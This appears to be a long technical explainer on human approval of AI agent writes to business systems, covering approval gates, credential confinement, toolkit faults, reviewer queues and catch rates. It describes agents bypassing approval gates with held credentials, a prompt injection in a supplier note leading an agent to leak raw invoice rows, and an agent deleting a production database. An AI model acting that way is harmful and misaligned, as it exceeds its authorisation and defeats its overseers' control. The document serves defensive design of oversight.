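# Human Approval of AI Agent Writes to Enterprise Systems of Record: Blocking Pre-Approval, Post-Action Audit and Plan-Level Approval

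## Systems of record and the three points at which a person can approve a write

An AI agent combines a language model with software tools so it can carry out a task in steps instead of only answering questions. Companies and public bodies now let agents work in ledgers, customer files, personnel databases and service desks. A write is any action that creates, changes or deletes an entry in one of these systems, and a mistaken write can do harm before anyone notices it. An organisation that wants a person to check the agent's writes must choose when that check happens. Under blocking pre-approval, a write takes effect only after a person approves it. Under post-action audit, the write takes effect first, and a person reviews it later and orders a reversal if it is wrong. Under plan-level approval, a person approves a set of intended writes once, and the agent executes them within limits that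 software enforces.

### Why these entries matter more than a draft

A system of record is the system whose data an organisation treats as authoritative for a given fact. The Washington Office of Financial Management's glossary entry *System of Record (SOR)* requires each piece of information to have exactly one such system. The organisation decides which system has this status, regardless of the technology. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *system of record* quotes a university policy under which one unit or computer system keeps the official copy of a record. Every other copy is for convenience, and staff must destroy it when they no longer need it.

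"System of record" is easily confused with two similar terms. Kosinski's *System of record vs. source of truth*, an explainer for IBM, reserves "source of truth" for a store that combines data from several systems of record. *SoR*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a "system of records", with an s, as a group of federal agency files about individuals that staff can retrieve by name or number.

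A chatbot's answer is only a suggestion. A person reads it and keeps it or throws it away, and it has no effect unless the person acts on it, according to *Human-in-the-loop vs Human-on-the-Loop* by Flowable, which sells software for running business processes. Once an invoice is in the ledger, however, the treasurer counts it as money owed, the payment program picks up its due date, and the auditor samples it at year end. None of them checks the supplier's original document unless something looks odd.

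A write commits when it takes effect and other users and systems can rely on it. The term comes from databases, but its business meaning is slightly different. Many accounting programs let a clerk "park" an invoice, which saves it without adding it to the accounts. The database has stored the invoice, but it has not committed in the business sense because nobody will pay it.

Agents sometimes write to a live system by accident when they were meant to change only a working copy. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to settings that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

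### An invented accounts-payable agent

Accounts payable is the department that records what a company owes its suppliers and pays them. In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable agent posts 400 supplier invoices, changes the bank details of 20 suppliers and assembles one payment run, a batch of payments sent to the bank together, in an eight-hour day. On average, the agent posts an invoice every 72 seconds and changes a supplier's bank details every 24 minutes.

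Each of these is a write class, a group of writes that fall under the same approval rule. An invoice with the wrong amount sits in the ledger until its payment date, so there is usually some time to find the error. A change of bank details moves no money by itself, but it sends every later payment for that supplier to the new account, so a fraudster who wants to divert payments will ask for this change. A payment run commits when the payment system releases it to the bank, so a person can stop it while the agent is still assembling the batch, before any money moves.

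### From the model's output to the commit

Suppose a supplier emails the company asking it to pay into a new bank account. The model reads the email but cannot edit the supplier file directly. Instead, it produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, in this case "change bank details", a supplier number and an account number. The software that runs the agent reads the call and would normally carry it out.

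The gate is a software component that sits between the call and the supplier file. It checks a proposed write and lets it through, holds it or refuses it. If the gate lets the change through, the request goes to the accounting system's interface, which other software uses to reach the system. The accounting system then makes its own checks, such as whether the supplier exists and whether this account may edit it. The write commits when the system stores the new number.

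Approval gates can sit in several places. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approval within a long-running workflow and approval just before model-written code calls a tool. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a confirmation feature that pauses the agent before it executes a particular function. The feature passes the function's name and parameter values to the surrounding application, which presents them to a user as a yes-or-no question. All these gates work only if the agent has no other way to make the same write. An agent that also holds a password for the accounting system, for example, could log in directly and bypass the gate.

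An instruction in the prompt ("always ask before changing bank details") is not a gate. Flowable, which sells a product in this area, correctly notes that a model can be steered past an instruction, whereas a process engine will not skip a step in the process it executes. AWS goes further and advises against letting a language model alone decide which requests need a person if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent. Whoever wrote the supplier's email may have included text meant to make the request look routine, and that text can mislead a second model too. A fixed rule that sends every change of bank details to a person avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the email says.

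Every request also reaches the accounting system under some account, and the system logs that account as the author of the write. There are three common arrangements:

- The agent has an account of its own. An administrator can then restrict it to the writes it needs, and the log separates its work from everyone else's.
- The agent borrows the account of the clerk it works for. It can then do whatever the clerk can do, and the log may not show which of the two made a change.
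- The agent shares an account with other programs, in which case the log may say little more than that some program made the change.

The first is the best of these for approval, because an approval is hard to interpret when nobody can tell who asked for it.

### Where the person's decision falls

The three patterns differ in when the person decides relative to the commit. Suppose the agent in the earlier example proposes the change of bank details at 10:00, and the day's payment run leaves at 15:00.

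With blocking pre-approval, the gate holds the change until a supervisor reviews it at noon. The supervisor calls the supplier on a phone number already on file, confirms the new account and approves the change, which then commits. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the supervisor rejects the change and the false account number never enters the supplier file.

With post-action audit, the write commits at 10:00 and the supervisor reviews it at, say, 16:00. She asks the same question and gets the same answer, but the payment run has already used the false number. The exposure window is the time between when a bad write commits and when it is reversed. Here it is at least six hours, but its length matters less than the payment made during it.

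Under plan-level approval, at 09:00 the supervisor approves a plan to post the day's invoices. Software turns the plan into a grant, which is a set of machine-enforced limits on what the agent may do. This grant allows up to 400 invoices, only from suppliers already on file, none above 5,000 dollars, and all before 17:00. The gate then compares each proposed invoice with the grant. As with blocking pre-approval, the supervisor decides before anything is committed, but without seeing the individual invoices. An invoice for 400 dollars that is wrongly proposed as 4,000 can therefore pass, because it is under the 5,000-dollar limit.

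Auditors classify controls as preventive if they stop an error before it takes effect, detective if they find it afterwards, and corrective if they repair the damage. Blocking pre-approval is preventive. Post-action audit is detective and needs a corrective control behind it, since finding a false account number achieves little if nobody changes it back. Plan-level approval prevents writes outside the grant but not bad writes inside it, which is a reason to add some review afterwards. These labels apply to the human decision rather than the whole system, so under post-action audit the gate can still act as a preventive control by automatically refusing a duplicate invoice.

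Responsibility also changes with the approval point. According to Flowable, a person who approves an action beforehand is responsible for that one decision, while a person who supervises is responsible for all the decisions the system makes. If one bad write out of 400 gets past the supervisor, it is harder to say what she did wrong.

The only count of what products do comes from Wang and colleagues, who examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. Fifteen had approval of individual operations, which is the same as blocking pre-approval. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which directories or interfaces the agent may reach, and a grant can be built from these. Fourteen let users write rules for the agent's behaviour. But the systems they name are mostly coding and general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Manus, where the person approving is usually the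 person who gave the task. None of their five categories is review after the fact, so the count cannot show how common post-action audit is.

### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Writers on this subject often call the first pattern synchronous and the second asynchronous. Unfortunately vendors use "asynchronous" for two quite different arrangements.

In one arrangement, the write waits for approval while the agent does other work. A Microsoft training module describes "asynchronous approval workflows" in which reviewers approve or reject requests through Teams, the company's chat program, without blocking the agent's execution. Microsoft recommends these workflows for high-stakes actions, which implies that the actions themselves wait for review. AWS likewise describes agents that start a task, acknowledge it at once and collect approvals in the background over minutes or hours. OpenAI's *human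 in the loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, covers an intermediate case in which approved tool calls can continue while unresolved ones stay pending and pause the run again.

In the other arrangement, the write commits first and a person reviews it later. Prefactor, another vendor, describes "asynchronous" workflows in which people review decisions after the fact, and medium-risk actions that the system logs for later review without delaying them. Flowable also uses "asynchronous" for a process that continues while a person supervises.

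A buyer who asks for "asynchronous approval" could get either blocking pre-approval or post-action audit, and the difference is crucial for changes of bank details. The buyer can tell them apart by asking what a rejection does. If it discards a proposal, the write had not committed, and the arrangement is blocking pre-approval. If somebody has to repair the supplier file after a rejection, the arrangement is post-action audit. Blocking holds up the write but doesn't necessarily stop the agent. The invented agent could post 100 invoices during the two hours in which its change of bank details waits for the supervisor.

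A system could announce a write and commit it after 30 minutes unless someone objects. By the same test, this is not blocking pre-approval. A person may well stop a bad write in that time, but if nobody sees the announcement, the write commits without anyone's approval.

### Older versions of the same choice

People who design machines have argued for half a century about where to put the human decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is usually cited as the origin of the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a human who does everything to a computer that acts as it sees fit. Levels five to seven are the relevant ones here. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it gives the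 human time to stop the action before carrying it out, as the 30-minute timer does. At level seven, it acts and then must tell the human what it did.

Plan-level approval resembles a control system that researchers in the same MIT laboratory were developing for a mechanical arm. The operator entered a string of commands, ran it to see whether it needed changes, saved it and could then start it with one button. The commands could include a condition on force, so that the arm did one thing if a nut was still on its bolt and another if it had come free. A stop button halted everything.

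In aviation, management by consent means that the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. For example, the Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Management by consent corresponds closely to blocking pre-approval. Management by exception matches post-action audit only loosely, because a pilot can object before or during a manoeuvre, while an auditor reviews writes that have already been committed. The MD-11 airliner, introduced in 1990, came closer to post-action audit. When a component failed, it reconfigured most of the affected systems itself and alerted the crew, who could review the result when they had time. Researchers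 in the field already worried that pilots would come to consent without thinking, and the same concern applies to people who approve an agent's writes.

Most finance departments already follow a rule that came from banking. As Kayhan (2024) describes it in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article for Citi's customers, one person, the maker, creates a request and a second person, the checker, approves it. The rule applies the general principle of segregation of duties, under which no single person or account may both initiate and approve the same transaction. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* lists segregation of duties, cross-checking and double signatures under the "four-eyes" principle and requires banks to have such controls. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* explains that someone with conflicting duties, and no second person to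 check them, may be able to conceal losses and errors as well as make them.

An agent fits the maker's role well enough, though Kayhan's rule refers to two individuals, and whether software can be one of them is for auditors and regulators to decide. The clerk using the agent poses a harder problem. If the agent works under her account and she approves its change of bank details, the log shows that one account both initiated and approved the transaction, which breaks the rule. Giving the agent its own account would put two accounts in the log, but the clerk would still have both told the agent to make the change and approved it, so someone else has to be the checker.

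## Blocking pre-approval: holding the write until a person decides

Blocking pre-approval is difficult mostly because of the wait. A supervisor may take hours to answer, and in that time the agent's program can restart, a clerk can edit the same supplier file, or the supervisor can go home. If she approves, the software must carry out exactly the write she saw, and only once. The agent's 10:00 proposal to change a supplier's bank details shows what each step requires.

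### Holding the write

The agent first proposes the write with its exact arguments: the supplier number, the field, the old account number and the new one. A summary such as "update supplier details" is not enough, because it could describe many different writes. The controls for this step are to validate the arguments and store a copy of them. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a production work-order system that does both. It checks the arguments against a list of permitted fields and types and, if the write needs approval, saves the complete call. After approval, the system executes the saved call, so the model cannot introduce errors by generating the arguments again.

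Next, the gate checks the proposal against the approval policy, which should be a fixed rule that no email can influence. In Pan and Hou's system, developers give each tool a risk level. The gate raises the level if, for example, the write affects more than ten records or cannot be undone, and lowers it if the write affects a single record. A write that ends up at "high" or above goes to a person. The developers marked 20 of the system's 85 tools as needing approval. Over four weeks and 1,247 writes, Pan and Hou counted 23 that the gate escalated needlessly. They don't report how many risky writes the gate let through, which matters more.

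A rule can also give two different results for the same write. LangChain, a company that makes toolkits for building agents, lets developers write a rule that checks a write's arguments, such as "ask a person if the amount is above 5,000 dollars". The toolkit evaluates the rule again when the agent resumes. LangChain's *human in the loop* guide warns that if the second result is "no approval needed", the tool runs and the toolkit ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. A rule that depends on the time of day or a running total could easily give a different result after a two-hour wait. The gate should therefore store its first result with the pending write and use that result when the agent resumes.

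The software then saves the agent's run and suspends it. The storage must be durable because a run held only in memory is lost when the program restarts. LangChain's LangGraph library writes the state of the run to a database and loads it again when the person answers. According to LangChain's *Interrupts* guide, the resumed run repeats the whole step that contains the pause, including any code before the pause. If that code creates a draft record, the company ends up with two drafts. Developers can avoid this by putting all code with such effects after the pause or in a separate step.

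### Asking a person and reading the answer

The request must go to someone who has authority over supplier files and did not ask for the change. A routing rule takes the requester's identity from the company's log-in system and removes that person from the list of possible approvers. If the rule relied on the agent's account of who had asked, a misled agent could send the request to the wrong person.

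The approver also needs enough information to judge the write. AWS recommends saving the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer, and showing them in the authenticated application where the reviewer decides. For a change of bank details, that means the supplier's email, the old and new account numbers and the phone number already on file. The next section covers whether reviewers then spot bad writes.

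The supervisor can approve, edit or reject the write, and the screen should offer only answers that the software will interpret correctly. LangChain's toolkit has a fourth option, "respond", which lets a person type a result in place of the tool's. The model treats the typed message as a successful result. If a supervisor typed "no, this looks like fraud", the model could continue as though the bank details had changed, so the option should not appear for writes.

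If the supervisor corrects the account number herself, nobody else has checked the new one. The simplest remedy is to treat her edit as a new proposal and send it to another approver. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, because heavily altered arguments may cause the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again.

If nobody answers an approval request, the system should treat it as refused. Developers have to set this up deliberately, because LangGraph waits indefinitely by default, as does the AWS workflow in *Wait for callback*, a Serverless Land sample for developers. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager. If they don't answer either, the software normally blocks the operation. The limits should be based on the business deadline. With a payment run at 15:00, the 10:00 request might pass to a second supervisor at 12:00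 and lapse at 14:00. Refusal can also cause problems, because a genuine supplier may have closed the old account. The company could leave that supplier out of the day's payment run until someone has made the call.

### Committing what the person approved

Suppose a clerk corrects the same supplier's account number at 11:00 after a phone call. At noon the supervisor approves the agent's request, which still shows the number from 10:00 as the current one. If the software carries out the request without rechecking the record, it overwrites the clerk's correction. The supervisor's approval has gone stale, meaning the facts behind it changed before the write committed.

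The usual control is a version number on each record, which goes up with every change. The gate saves the version number when the agent proposes a write, and the accounting system accepts the write only if the number hasn't changed. LangChain's guide advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, and to confirm that the permission is still valid. Someone else can still change the record between the rereading and the write, so it is safer for the accounting system to compare the versions as part of the write itself.

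The last step is the commit, and here it matters who holds the password. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that the person who approved a code change on GitHub used to hold the log-in session that authorised it, so approving and executing went together. With an agent, the two can come apart, because the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the change somewhere else. Their remedy is credential confinement, under which only the component that checks approvals holds the credential for the write. A company can enforce this in three ways, alone or together:

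- It can issue a short-lived access token that is valid for one particular write, and give it only to that component.
- It can block the agent's network access to the accounting system, so that every request has to pass through the component.
- It can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot read the credential.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the approval prompt.

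The component also needs protection against duplicates. Suppose it sends an approved invoice to the accounting system and the connection drops before the reply. It cannot determine whether the invoice posted. If it tries again, the company may record the debt twice, and if it does not, the invoice may never reach the ledger. An idempotency key, a unique label that the component attaches to the write, solves this. The accounting system stores the labels it has already processed. When a label arrives a second time, the system returns the first result and posts nothing.

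Pan and Hou's system computes the label from selected fields of the write and stores it for 24 hours by default. If a developer selected only the supplier and the amount, two genuine invoices for 400 dollars on the same day would get the same label, and the system would discard the second. A retry after 24 hours would post a duplicate. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive the label from the approval record, so repeated attempts under one approval carry the same label. Either method works only if the accounting system supports such labels. If it doesn't, the component should search for the invoice number before it tries again.

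### Binding the approval to the write

A log entry that reads "supervisor approved" does not identify the account number she saw. Binding is the technical link that makes her approval valid for that exact write and no other. Bindschaedler and colleagues build it from a hash, a short code computed from a piece of content. Any alteration to the content produces a different code. Their software saves each decision in a file to which it can only add entries, together with the hash of the approved write and the evidence shown to the reviewer. Before the write commits, the component that holds the credential checks four conditions:

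1. The route that the workflow actually took to the write passed through the approval step required on that route. An approval from a different branch of the workflow does not count.
2. The decision was made under the version of the approval policy, and the set of earlier decisions, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
3. The write about to commit has the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edited the write, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can commit.
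4. If the software reused an earlier decision, the context matches exactly, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid, and the software has added a new record. If it applied an automatic rule, the write passed that rule's checks.

If any condition fails, the write does not commit. In the example, the third condition would fail if the new account number changed after the supervisor approved the request. Under the second condition, a request that has been waiting since 10:00 stays under the old policy even if the company tightens the policy at 11:00. The company must cancel the request if it wants the new policy to apply.

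The design does not replace the version check, because none of the four conditions tests whether the supplier file has changed since 10:00, and the design gives no guarantee about changes in outside systems. Developers can combine the two by including the record's version number in the proposed write, so that the hash covers the number and the accounting system can compare it with the current version.

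Two kinds of test support the design. In the first, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial workflow plans and introduced faults into some of them: a missing approval step, a step of the wrong type, or a step that covered only some of the routes. Their checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which shows that the algorithm works as intended. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test whether an agent could get around the component or steal its credential.

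For the second test, they replayed 271,035 records of past human decisions: 33,056 on code changes written by agents, 236,532 on machine translations and 1,447 on writing suggestions. The replay reproduced the hash of the reviewed item in all 252,386 records that included the item. They also measured how many reviews the software could have skipped by reusing an earlier decision on an identical case. It could have skipped 0.9 percent of code-change reviews, and the reused decisions almost never differed from what the human had decided. It could have skipped 16.8 percent of translation reviews, but the outcome differed from the human's in 5.3 percent of all cases. Adding a rule that let "low-risk" translations skip review raised the share of reviews skipped to 25 percent and doubled the disagreement. About 63 percent of the translations exempted by this rule alone differed from the human's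 version.

Nearly every invoice is new, so invoices are probably closer to code changes than to translations, and reuse would probably not save reviewers much work. The translation result is more useful as a warning about exemptions. The stored records did let Bindschaedler and colleagues trace the extra disagreement to one rule. But as they acknowledge, they did not compare the design with any approval system in actual use. None of the records came from a finance department or included proof of a reviewer's authority. The design also assumes one decision-maker per approval step, so a payment run that needs two signatures would require an extension, which they list as an open problem.

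### Four ways to build the pause

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's user is asked to confirm the write during the session, in the same application. AWS offers a yes-or-no confirmation and also "return of control", which passes the whole call to the surrounding application so that it can validate or change the arguments before anyone sees them. OpenAI's toolkit pauses the run at a sensitive call and gives the application a list of pending calls and a snapshot of the run. The application passes the snapshot back after the decision, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*.

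An approval in OpenAI's toolkit normally covers one call, identified by its ID. Developers can also choose an "always approve" option, which applies the same answer to every later call of that tool in the run. With that option, if the accounts-payable agent made its 20 changes of bank details in one run, approving the first would also approve the other 19, whatever account numbers they contained. Another drawback for finance work is that the person who approves within the session is usually the person who gave the agent the task.

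Callback workflows allow the approver to be someone else. AWS (2019) introduced them before today's agents existed, for tasks such as reviewing documents. The workflow pauses at a step and issues a token, a code that identifies that step. A separate approval application receives the token, shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token with her decision. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so the reviewer never handles it. The agent must not have these credentials, or it could approve its own request.

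AWS offers two timeouts for such a pause. One limits the total wait. The other, which AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat* describes, expires unless it regularly receives a signal that the task is still making progress. An approval application could send that signal automatically when no reviewer is present, so a request for human approval also needs the limit on the total wait.

A third arrangement puts the decision on a second device, usually the approver's phone. The standard for this is *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, known as CIBA (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021). The application sends a request naming the approver to the identity provider, the service that manages log-ins. The provider immediately returns a request ID with an expiry time, then contacts the approver's phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses. If she approves, the application gets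 an access token by checking with the provider at intervals, by requesting it after a notification, or by having the provider send it directly. The request ID stops working once the application has redeemed it. Refusal and expiry produce different error codes, so the company can tell whether the approver refused or the request expired without a decision.

CIBA was designed for people at a bank counter or a petrol pump, and the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts it to financial services. It is better at establishing who approved than what they approved, because the approver's consent releases an access token that may permit more than one write. The standard allows a short message on both devices so that the approver can match them, but the message is optional. A gate that relies on CIBA should therefore also compare the write with the details shown on the approver's phone. The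 expiry time also needs attention, because the standard's example uses 120 seconds, which is hardly enough time to phone a supplier.

IBM has announced a product that uses CIBA for agents, with the identity company Auth0 and the hardware-key maker Yubico. The approver sees a request, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, and must touch a hardware key to approve the riskiest actions. The touch is strong evidence that someone with the key was present, but not that the approver read the request. The announcement includes no test results.

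In all three arrangements, the agent can sit idle while it waits, which slows routine work. If the hypothetical agent takes 72 seconds to prepare an invoice and then stops for a two-minute review, each invoice takes 3.2 minutes, even if a reviewer is always free. It would finish 150 invoices in eight hours, compared with 400 without the wait.

The fourth arrangement lets the agent keep working. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives an ID for the pending approval, works on other tasks, and returns to the write when a message delivers the decision. Developers need to handle the wait outside the agent's process. On AWS's service for running agents, a process that blocks while it waits for a reviewer stops answering status checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. The agent also needs to track which tasks depend on the pending write. For example, it should not add a supplier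 to a payment run while a change to that supplier's bank details is pending.

### When the software loses or ignores the answer

An approval system has to block the actions a person rejects and complete the ones they approve. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both by examining the resulting business records and requests instead of relying on the agent's claim that it had finished.

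Three models each handled 100 cases in a simulated online shop, once with the customer's approval and once with a rejection. No gate controlled access to the shop's tools, so the models themselves had to follow the customer's decision. They completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In some of the seven failures, a model asked again for permission it already had, and in one it confused two addresses. At least one failure was defensible, because the model had found a price difference to report to the customer. The rejection result is encouraging, but with 100 cases per model, the true rate of carrying out rejected actions could still be as high as 3.7 percent. That is too high for changes to bank details, so the gate is still necessary.

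The toolkits that run the models did worse. In CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved steps never ran after the workflow resumed. The software had stored the approval, but in workflows with parallel branches or a choice of routes, the approved step was no longer scheduled. None of the 672 rejected steps ran, and after a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 approved steps did. The 50% failure rate reflects the mix of situations Deng and colleagues chose to test, built from 42 tasks, and is not an estimate of the rate CrewAI's users would see.

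Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. Deng and colleagues gave it three tasks, each with two order cancellations, and approved both. When the approvals arrived in one reply, the software carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with every model, but it carried out both when they arrived separately. LangChain's guide warns of a related fault that can run tools twice. If one of several answers sent together is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear as pending, and they run again if a reviewer answers again. A supervisor with 20 changes of bank details to review would naturally want to approve them together, so it is safer for the software to send each answer separately, with its request's ID.

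A third toolkit, Agno, acted on stale approvals. In a simulated bank, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then settled and used up the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four runs with each model, although Deng and colleagues had to adapt the set-up for two of the three models. In a second test, the person withdrew the approval in a new message and approved a different transfer. Agno made the original transfer before it processed the message. Withdrawing an approval therefore has to cancel the stored approval itself, because the agent may process a message too late.

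Deng and colleagues also examined workflows that users of n8n, an automation tool, had published. They selected 100 with approval steps that looked interpretable and could compare the effects of "Approve" and "Reject" in 59. Four of the 59 performed the protected action after "Reject". Three sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a social media post without checking the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. An auditor who looked only for an approval step would have passed all four.

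These tests show that faults of this kind exist in software people use. They do not estimate how often approvals fail in companies, because Deng and colleagues looked for risky situations on purpose. A company can easily check for the faults itself. It can reject a test change and see whether the change still reached the supplier file, approve two test invoices at once and count the ledger entries, or alter a record while a request is pending. It should repeat these checks after each upgrade, since the faults were found in particular versions.

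### How long invoices wait for a reviewer

Suppose the invented company sends every invoice to a person. The agent submits 400 invoices in eight hours, or 50 an hour. If a review takes two minutes on average, one reviewer can handle 30 an hour and two can handle 60, so two reviewers are busy 50/60, or 83 percent, of the time. A queue still forms, even though the reviewers have time to spare overall, because invoices arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others.

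The standard model for this is the M/M/2 queue, which assumes random arrivals at a steady average rate, review times that vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and two reviewers who share one queue. Write ρ for the share of time the reviewers are busy. The probability that a new invoice finds both of them occupied is

2ρ² / (1 + ρ) = 2 × 0.833² / 1.833 ≈ 0.76.

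The mean wait is this probability divided by the spare capacity, which is 60 − 50 = 10 invoices an hour. That gives 0.076 hours, or about 4.5 minutes, before the review begins. The same model for three reviewers gives a very different picture:

| | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time each is busy | 83% | 56% |
| Chance that an invoice has to wait | 76% | 30% |
| Mean wait before review | 4.5 minutes | 27 seconds |
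| Invoices that wait more than 15 minutes | 6%, or about 25 a day | almost none |

The third reviewer raises capacity by 50 percent and cuts the mean wait by 90 percent. For ordinary invoices, the shorter wait doesn't justify the expense, since an invoice due in 30 days can easily wait 4.5 minutes. A stronger reason to add the third person is that two reviewers have little spare capacity. When one goes to lunch for an hour, 50 invoices arrive and the other can review only 30, leaving a backlog of 20 that takes about two hours to clear after both are back. With three reviewers, the remaining two can keep up while one is away.

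The estimate depends heavily on when invoices arrive and how long reviews take. Queues would be shorter if the agent produced invoices at regular intervals, and much longer if it processed the morning's email in a single burst. The 20 changes of bank details come to 2.5 an hour, and if each takes ten minutes because of the phone call, they add 25 minutes of work to the 100 minutes that an hour's invoices require. Two reviewers have only 120 minutes an hour between them, so the queue would grow all day. Three could handle the load and would be busy 69 percent of the time.

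## How often reviewers catch a bad write before it happens

Two or three full-time reviewers are a large expense for one agent, justified mainly by the bad writes they stop. Their catch rate is the share of bad writes they stop. Suppose one invoice in 100 is wrong, so the hypothetical agent proposes four wrong invoices a day. Reviewers with a catch rate of 75 percent would let one of the four into the ledger, while those with a catch rate of 14 percent would let in three or four. Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions have found catch rates close to both figures.

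### One dangerous command in a long session

The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The paper describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

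The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, regardless of session length. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so a person and the classifier together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

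Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so they need more scrutiny than a neutral party's would. The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have approved commands more freely than they would at work. The article doesn't report how often testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. It also doesn't report whether the dangerous command was placed at random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which would explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent.

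The commands also differ from business records because a programmer can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, while a fraudster's account number looks like any other. Neither the 13.6 percent figure nor the 89 percent figure can be carried over to changes of bank details.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. Anthropic said then that the classifier could not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises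 users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure is limited evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. The experiment is more informative because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

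Surveys give some idea of how carefully people read approval prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, reviewers may do better on changes to bank details than on routine invoices. These answers are self-reported, though, and people who approve without reading may not notice that they do it.

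Some reviewers may pay less attention to approval requests because they have another chance to catch mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers review requests less closely when they also watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary. A finance supervisor who sees only the requests in her queue doesn't have that second chance.

Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover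 only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails overall.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a bad write if the approval request doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile a set of invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. It is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

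The invented company could have the same problem with its payment run. A $9,000 payment to a long-standing supplier looks ordinary unless the screen also shows that the agent changed the supplier's account number two hours earlier in response to an email.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

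| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

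The last screen quoted the user's instruction, stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), and highlighted the log entries that supported the statement. It didn't show the volunteers whether the action broke the instruction.

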